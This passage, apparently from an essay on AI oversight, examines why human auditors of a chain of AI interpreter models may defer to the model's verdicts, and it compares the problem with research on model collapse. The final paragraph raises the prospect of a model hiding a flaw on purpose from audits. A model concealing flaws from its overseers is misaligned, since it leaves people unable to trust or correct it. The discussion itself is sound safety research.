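Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without doing any research. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, although another two scored only 50% and 58%. Because the group was so small, this is only weak evidence that seeing GPT-4's answers held the best researchers back.

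An auditor who always ends up agreeing with the interpreter catches none of its misses, so the repair rate would be zero. The audit would still look fresh, because the auditor had gathered new evidence. Worse, each audit would make everyone more confident in the chain.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. Of 192 people who questioned a chatbot about similar problems, half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but those who read them were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Auditors could read a case for passing M10 and a case for rejecting it. They could also write down their own findings before seeing M9's verdict.

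These participants were not interpretability experts, and they were answering factual questions instead of examining a model. Experts who can run experiments might resist the bias better. But they would probably be auditing an interpreter with a far better record than 75%, which would make agreeing even more tempting.

### A parallel from training on model-made data

In one well-studied case, contact with the original evidence stops errors from growing over many generations. When developers train each new model on text or images that the previous one produced, quality can decline until the models are useless. Researchers call this model collapse.

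In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation predicted real stories less well than the last. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones and kept the originals, the models got no worse. This held for every model size they tried, from 9 million to 125 million parameters.

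They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replaces the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after n generations is n times that of the first. If data accumulates, generation i contributes 1/i of the total data, and its effect on the squared error is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

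| What happens to the old data | Error after 10 generations, as a multiple of the first | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data replaces it | 10 | 50 | Keeps growing |
| A larger amount of new data replaces it each time | 2.9 | 4.5 | Keeps growing, slowly |
| New data joins it | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

A chain in which each interpreter relies only on the one before it resembles the case where new data replaces the old. Like the original data, fresh human audits are meant to give later generations information that doesn't depend on the earlier ones.

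Later work broadly supports the result but adds conditions. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms it in three settings and finds that models stay stable even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep, and how the dataset's size changes.

A little fresh data may not be enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that errors in one type of image-generating model still accumulated when 10% of each generation's data was fresh. Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, one kind of image model slowly got worse. It still produced varied faces but lost details such as glasses.

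*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which a model can stop improving with more training data even if only 0.1% of that data is model-made. This is consistent with the bound, because an error can stay below a limit without shrinking. But keeping the error from growing may be much easier than making it as small as developers need.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest parallel to an audit. An outside verifier, which could be a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each piece of model-made data. An image model that started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of this process, until its pictures looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

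In the long run, however, their theory predicts that the model will converge on the verifier's beliefs about the data. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. Human auditors who always overlook the same kind of mechanism could have a similar effect on a chain, no matter how many models they reject.

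The parallel is weaker in other ways. Model collapse concerns average quality, but a model with a low average error could still contain one mechanism that disqualifies it. The errors in these experiments are accidental, so they partly cancel out when developers combine data from many generations, whereas a model might hide a flaw on purpose. The original stories remain good training data for the hundredth generation, but a human audit of M2 provides very little evidence about M10. People would therefore have to find ways to audit each new model rather than rely on records of old audits.
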